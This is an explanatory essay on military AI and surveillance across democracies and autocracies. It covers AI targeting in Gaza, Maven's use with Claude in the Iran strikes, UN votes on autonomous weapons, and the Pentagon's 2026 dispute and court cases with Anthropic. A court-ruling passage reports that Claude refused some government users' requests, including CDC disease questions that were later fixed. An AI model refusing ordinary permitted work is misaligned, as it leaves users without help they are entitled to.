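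The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A database that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group can fairly be called either an intelligence tool or an AI system, and both sides agree that officers reviewed the names, though they disagree about how carefully. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A 20-second check of whether the target is a man would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

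Later reporting supported the claims about civilian deaths. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military also capped the total number of civilians endangered at 500 a day, but dropped this cap after two days. It acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said they remained lawful.

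In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that, as of May 2025, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. These figures imply that roughly five in six of the dead were civilians. The true civilian share is probably somewhat lower, since the army could not name every fighter it killed, and the military disputed the figures. Nobody has published a count of deaths in strikes that began with Lavender or the Gospel, Israel's AI targeting systems.

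The Israeli military's own investigations have rarely led to punishment. In 88% of 52 reported investigations into alleged abuses by Israeli soldiers, the military found no fault or left the case unresolved, according to Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity. Israel has officers willing to talk to journalists and outlets willing to publish what they say, which are advantages over a closed state, but neither is known to have stopped the use of Lavender.

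### Microsoft's cut-off

In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in such volume that staff spoke of "a million calls an hour". Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

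Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Employees had been protesting against the contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them, some for occupying Smith's office.

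The decision covered only one unit's use of certain services, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings, apparently to another American provider. Still, a private company cut off part of an allied army's surveillance because journalists had exposed it. No Chinese or Russian supplier is known to have done the same to its own government's army or an ally's.

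### Russian drones in Ukraine

Radio jamming explains much of the interest in AI drones. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone through a live video link, and jammers often cut that link as the drone nears its target. Software that recognises the vehicle the pilot has chosen can guide the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot still chooses what to attack, so these drones are not autonomous weapons.

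Russia and Ukraine both use AI in their war. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, published by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes AI-assisted drones on both sides that help with surveillance, targeting and attack. It also quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, who told the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy." Some versions of Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target, have carried image-recognition hardware. Ukrainian officials have found Nvidia computing modules and cameras in a few of the long-range Shahed drones that Russia fires at cities.

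The strongest claim about Russian autonomy is that a smaller drone, the V2U, can search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said this in June 2025, adding that the drone uses a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia module. The V2U navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored images of the ground. If the agency's description is right, it is an autonomous weapon. But the evidence comes from Russia's enemy and from wreckage. Wreckage can show what a drone's computer is able to do, but seldom whether a person approved a particular strike.

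The worst documented Russian drone attacks on civilians did not need AI. Around Kherson, a southern city across the river from Russian positions, pilots watching through live cameras have chased and bombed pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances. Russian Telegram channels posted the videos. The UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded in 2025 that these attacks were part of a deliberate campaign and amounted to crimes against humanity. Russia rejects these findings.

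A human in control is therefore a weak safeguard when the person giving orders wants to kill civilians. Kherson is also the strongest evidence in this field for the values premise, because an autocracy's forces attacked civilians there on purpose. Israeli officers told Abraham that they had accepted very high civilian deaths to kill militants. International law treats that differently from deliberately targeting civilians, although the distinction did not protect the families who lived above a man flagged as a target.

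### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main targeting support system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, whose software ICE uses to find people to deport, later built the current version, the Maven Smart System. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version of the system.

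Maven combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible vehicles, launchers or buildings, and an operator can send one through a digital queue for approval to attack. The software can also suggest which aircraft or weapon to use. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of 2,000.

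In February 2024, a senior official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg reported that year that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. The algorithms have almost certainly improved since then, but the Pentagon does not publish error rates from combat.

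Use of Maven expanded sharply in 2026. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the military also used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic was by then refusing to lift its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, but those bans still allowed officers to use the model to help choose targets that a person would approve.

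Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that people always made the final decision about what to attack, and that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The speed is an advantage if officers spend the time they save on checking. But verifying 1,000 targets a day would take about 167 hours of work daily, even at ten minutes per target. Many diplomats and campaigners at UN meetings on military AI in Geneva in 2026 warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment and lead to more civilian deaths, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

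On the first day of the bombing, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said it had killed more than 150 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed US forces, who had relied on outdated intelligence about a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The report did not blame AI, and Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been involved. A person using the same intelligence could have made the same mistake, but software that processes targets faster will also carry an old error through to a strike faster unless someone is assigned to check for it.

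In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the army and air force and moved to close the Pentagon office that worked to reduce civilian casualties. Congress and the press can still investigate strikes, so the American record is easier to examine than the Russian or Chinese one. But these investigations come after the strikes, and Iranian families have almost no chance of suing the US military in an American court.

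### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this requirement by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Many people wrongly believe that the directive requires a person to approve each attack.

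The directive's main safeguard is a review in which senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They must confirm that the weapon has been tested, that operators can understand it, and that it complies with the laws of war. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

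The directive's 2023 text was still in force in early 2026, when the Pentagon cited it in an agreement with OpenAI. Because the directive is an internal order, the administration can rewrite it without a vote, though a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes within 30 days. Another law requires annual reports to Congress on which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says the Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons.

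Neither China nor Russia has published rules as detailed as the US directive. This is an advantage for the United States, because officers, contractors and members of Congress can quote the directive when they object to something. But the directive doesn't apply to Maven, because Maven proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack them.

### What China's army buys

Evidence about China's military AI comes mostly from purchase notices. CSET researchers counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military and its suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were universities and private companies with no long history of defence work, which fits Beijing's policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces.

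DeepSeek's models appear often in newer Chinese military documents. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen People's Liberation Army (PLA) tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle in February that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Other patents and tenders described robot dogs that scout in packs and drone swarms that recognise and follow targets.

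These documents support Anthropic's claim that the PLA buys commercial Chinese models and wants them for unmanned vehicles. They don't show that the systems work or that any unit uses them in operations, and Reuters could not determine which products the PLA had deployed. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles published between 2017 and 2022 and found that Chinese specialists often worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust.

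*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China's army is trying to automate almost everything it does, while Beijing keeps its position on autonomous weapons deliberately ambiguous. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The ban would have covered hardly anything, because China's definition included only weapons that could not be stopped once launched and could also learn beyond what their makers expected.

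China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, though border fighting with Vietnam continued through the 1980s, so there is no Chinese equivalent of Gaza or Minab to examine. Beijing might be more restrained than Washington with the same tools, or it might only have had no occasion to use them. Because the United States and Israel have been at war, this difference distorts the comparison, as does visibility bias.

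### Votes at the United Nations

Governments' formal positions can be compared more directly through their votes at the UN. The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons. These resolutions are not binding and mostly call for further talks. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in favour, 3 voted against and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In December 2025 the result was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The assembly also voted that day on two related resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

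| | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not oppose | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |

By 2025 the United States and Israel voted with Russia and North Korea on all three resolutions, while China opposed none. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Washington had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. The US delegation said it changed its vote because the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare connects this to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

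If he is right, the race has narrowed the difference between the American and Russian positions. Advocates of racing want the United States to lead so that democracies can write the rules for military AI, but the US government now opposes many of the rules that other democracies propose. The vote also mattered for systems such as Lavender and Maven, because the military AI resolution set up the Geneva meetings where governments discuss targeting software that keeps a person in the process. The talks on autonomous weapons mostly don't cover such software.

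Across all countries, regime type still made some difference to the vote on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Of the 13 states that opposed it or abstained, nine were autocracies and four were democracies (Argentina, Israel, Poland and the United States), although roughly half of the world's countries are democracies. But most autocracies also voted in favour, so a government's vote is weak evidence of its regime type.

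Being a military power, or being near a hostile one, seems to matter more than being a democracy. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or have reason to fear it, abstained on the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. India voted with Russia against the first such resolution in 2023, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and abstained the following year. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, though its government would dispute that. Human Rights Watch names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having repeatedly used the consensus rule in Geneva to block treaty talks.

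### The review conference of November 2026

That rule belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and any of them can block a decision. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how the talks spread to New York last year. This gave supporters of a treaty a second place to argue for it. In September 2026 an expert group of the convention's members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but the United States and Russia had weakened it beforehand.

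The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. A coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico but not Britain, wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven democracies led the effort: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

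Russia held up the opening day with a dispute about the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Magnus Løvold favours a treaty, and much of his account comes from delegates in closed meetings.

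On Friday night the supporters made several concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced the protocol with "an instrument" that would have binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included negotiating prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and by half past three the draft no longer mentioned negotiations or prohibitions and restrictions.

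The final text gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. That is generous, since any member can still prevent the result from becoming law, but the group now has to write a text by a deadline.

Russia objected to the process itself and argued that existing law already covered these weapons. The American delegation accepted talks but preferred voluntary norms, and it can cite a published US directive when it says that states can regulate themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the opponents. Pakistan, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy, told the conference that its credibility depended on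 this decision. Some of the governments that most want limits on these weapons are democracies, but the United States, the democracy most likely to win the AI race, is among those resisting them.

Agreements outside the UN have also lost support. In September 2024, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, according to BTW Media, and the United States joined China in refusing.

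### Human control of nuclear weapons

The only direct agreement between the United States and China on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China had previously refused to say this to American officials, and two months before the meeting it had declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar pledge, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports.

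Both governments gave up little by making the statement, because neither is known to have wanted software to launch missiles. It is not legally binding and has no means of verification. But it is evidence that a democracy and an autocracy can agree on a limit when both would suffer from crossing it, even while they compete in other areas.

The 2025 resolution on nuclear command was broader, demanding human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, including any AI in it. Nine countries voted against it, including six of the nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea). The American, British and French governments had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use these weapons, so their votes do not mean that they would let software launch them. But the votes do leave those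 governments freer to use AI in the warning and communications systems that inform such decisions. Klare notes that many experts, including former military officials, consider this dangerous because false or corrupted data could push a leader who still has full control into a hasty launch.

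## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons

Microsoft limited a foreign customer when it cut off an Israeli intelligence unit, but Anthropic tried to set limits for its own government. President Trump and the Pentagon responded by trying to shut the company out of federal business. The dispute became a test of whether a private firm can restrain a democracy's use of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who made the fullest recent case for an American lead in AI, had called in a January 2026 essay for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

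### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Pentagon officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 they signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its rules for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had installed.

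In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

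Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without a person, given the harm a mistake could do, though better models could remove that objection. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", a problem that better models make worse.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never claim a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that would bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger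 to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if that activity had nothing to do with defence.

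The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, complied that day by cutting off Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything "ASAP". Nobody in the record appears to have asked what law allowed this. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

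Hegseth did not formally label Anthropic a supply-chain risk until 3 March. He relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, described the company as hostile. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws that it had to challenge in different courts. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that this partly explains why the judges reached different results.

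| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it guards against | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin suspended the bans | 8 April: three judges refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

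Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before Trump's order. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit judges called the legal questions novel and difficult, postponed them, and considered only the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. In their per curiam statement of 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they weighed a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during the war then under way in Iran. They also cited Amodei's statement to staff that Claude was second in the app store as evidence that the refusal had won Anthropic customers. The exclusion before them was narrower than the one Hegseth had announced, since it kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors'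 work for the Pentagon but let contractors use it for other customers.

### Lin's ruling

Under Lin's final ruling, the government may buy its AI from any company it likes and may lawfully end a contract, but it may not use its wider powers to penalise a company for criticising it.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win only by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic would have created the same risk by refusing the contract term even if Amodei had never spoken publicly.

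Lin rejected this based on the evidence. The Pentagon had accepted the same two bans for two years while granting Anthropic high security clearances, and nobody there had raised a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also backed away from the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Meanwhile, officials had been discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

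She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. When Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer, which suggests how far the government's theory could reach.

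Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Within days, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was correct, because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

### The appeals court's ruling

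Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Her two colleagues disagreed, and on 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion.

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as merely skilful control and "deny" as merely declining to allow something, so the company's motives did not matter. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

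The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that Claude had refused some requests from government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. Katsas concluded from this that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. On due process, he held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

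Lin had examined similar incidents and found little cause for concern. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their questions about disease, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The disagreement about the operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. These are weak grounds for fearing sabotage, but on Katsas's reading the Pentagon did not need to fear sabotage to justify the ban.

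In her dissent, Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to target "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is a supply-chain risk. That reading could cover many companies besides Anthropic, since every large American developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

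Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Unless a higher court overturns Lin's ruling, agencies cannot enforce the government-wide ban or the boycott by contractors.

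Both courts accept that the Pentagon doesn't have to buy Claude. They disagree on whether applying a formal label that also binds other companies still counts as choosing a supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Declining to buy Claude would have ended the dispute without harming Anthropic's reputation, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do so.

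### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes, and announced no exceptions like Anthropic's.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but said it kept three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It planned to protect these limits partly by providing the models only through the cloud, so that they could not run on a drone. It would also operate its own safety filters and keep its cleared staff involved.

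The contract's wording was weaker than the list of limits. In the passages that OpenAI published, the Pentagon agreed not to let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or its own policy required human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. The original surveillance terms mostly restated existing law. After heavy criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides then added a promise that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it buys. They also agreed that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the system.

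Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. He was describing a competitor on the day he lost the Pentagon's business. The ban on using purchased data, added later, goes beyond what the law required. But whether any of these safeguards works depends on contracts and classified systems that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and opposed the label on Anthropic. Some of its employees, with others from Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

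Anthropic's refusal thus did little to limit what the military could do with AI, since a supplier's refusal constrains a government only if the other suppliers are much worse or also refuse. When Google left Project Maven, for example, Palantir took over the work. But the dispute did make the terms of military AI contracts a public issue, and the resulting criticism led a competitor to tighten its own terms.

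### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can remove Amodei. A company's veto could also favour causes that Anthropic's supporters would dislike. In 2022, for example, Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully than Hegseth did. He works for a think tank allied with Trump and filed a brief for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the supplier of a critical military system cannot keep control over lawful uses of it. Amodei conceded much of this when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military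 decisions.

The reply is that "lawful" permits too much. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, as ICE does on a large scale. When Congress and the courts set the main rules on surveillance, agencies needed analysts to make sense of such records and never had enough to watch everybody. AI can combine the records into a profile of each person with little human work. A form of surveillance can therefore be lawful only because nobody expected it to become possible. The Pentagon can change the rules on autonomous weapons more easily, because it writes them itself.

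The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but argued that people's privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people, whether they run companies or agencies, and that Congress should write the limits into law. This position is the most convincing because a statute would bind every supplier and every administration, while Anthropic could abandon its bans at any time or lose the contract to a company without them. Until Congress passes such a law, a supplier's refusal is useful mainly because it is public and can prompt legislators to act.

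### Chinese companies' duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask companies for help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

Western officials often cite this law as proof that Chinese companies must obey any request. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the text is vaguer than that, and that it matters less because the party can pressure a company without it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, said in 2019 that he would refuse to hand over customers' data, but no public case has tested his promise.

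Foreign intelligence law also lets the American government compel communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Yahoo challenged such an order in a secret court and lost in 2008. Apple publicly refused in 2016 to write software that would unlock a terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI dropped its request after finding another way in. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have moved the United States closer to the Chinese model, but he did not carry out the threat.

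No Chinese company is publicly known to have refused an AI contract with the army or police on principle, or to have sued over the consequences. Chinese companies sometimes resist the state to protect their business. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. Criticizing the state publicly is riskier. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, attacked China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the regulators halted the record share sale of Ant, the payments company he controlled, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. Ant did not challenge the decision in court.

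Trump and Hegseth also set out to punish a company that had criticised them, and they acted within a day. Anthropic could sue, its competitors' employees could support it, and a judge suspended the bans within a month. Some Chinese companies may have turned down requests in private, but the secrecy rule in the 2017 law would forbid them to say so.

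## What cross-country data show about regime type and AI surveillance

China, the United States, Britain, Hungary, Russia and Israel are six of about 180 countries, and they attract attention partly because something went wrong in them. Researchers have collected data on more countries to see whether the same differences appear elsewhere. They know a fair amount about which governments own AI surveillance tools and who sold them, but much less about how many people the tools harm.

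### Who owns the tools

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was one of the first global counts of countries using AI surveillance. Steven Feldstein, a political scientist, and volunteer assistants searched news reports, company documents and academic articles on 176 countries for evidence of facial recognition, "smart policing" software that analyses crime data, and "safe city" networks that link cameras and sensors to a command centre. They accepted blogs and minor websites only when several other sources agreed. A country counted as a user if its government had any of these tools.

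Feldstein (2019) found that at least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance, including 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. He concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of who adopts the technology. Military spending, which tends to go with wealth and technical capacity, is a better one, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the tools. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reported that the number had risen to 97 countries, of which 52 were democracies. About half of the world's countries were democracies at the time, so the difference between regime types remained small.

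It is hard to tell how a government uses a tool just from knowing that it has one. Feldstein recorded only whether a country had the technology, so a single city's trial of facial recognition counts as much as China's national camera network. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objects in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that this hides how much more China uses these tools than Western democracies do. Feldstein corrected some entries after talking to IPVM. He had not scored how heavily each country used the tools because so little was known that the scores would have reflected his own biases. He also left out at least eight countries, most of them autocracies, including Belarus, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, because he had only anecdotal evidence about them. Secrecy therefore probably lowered the figures for autocracies.

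Some governments get little from the surveillance equipment they buy. Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater".

### What facial recognition did for China's police

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used data from China to test whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. The hypothesis was that police buy AI to control protest, and that these contracts then help companies develop more AI.

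"AI-tocracy" compares unrest in China with government purchases from facial recognition companies, quarter by quarter, in each prefecture, the level of government below a province. The unrest data are 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from the world's news. The purchase data come from a search of nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies. Police and other security agencies made about 28,000 of those purchases.

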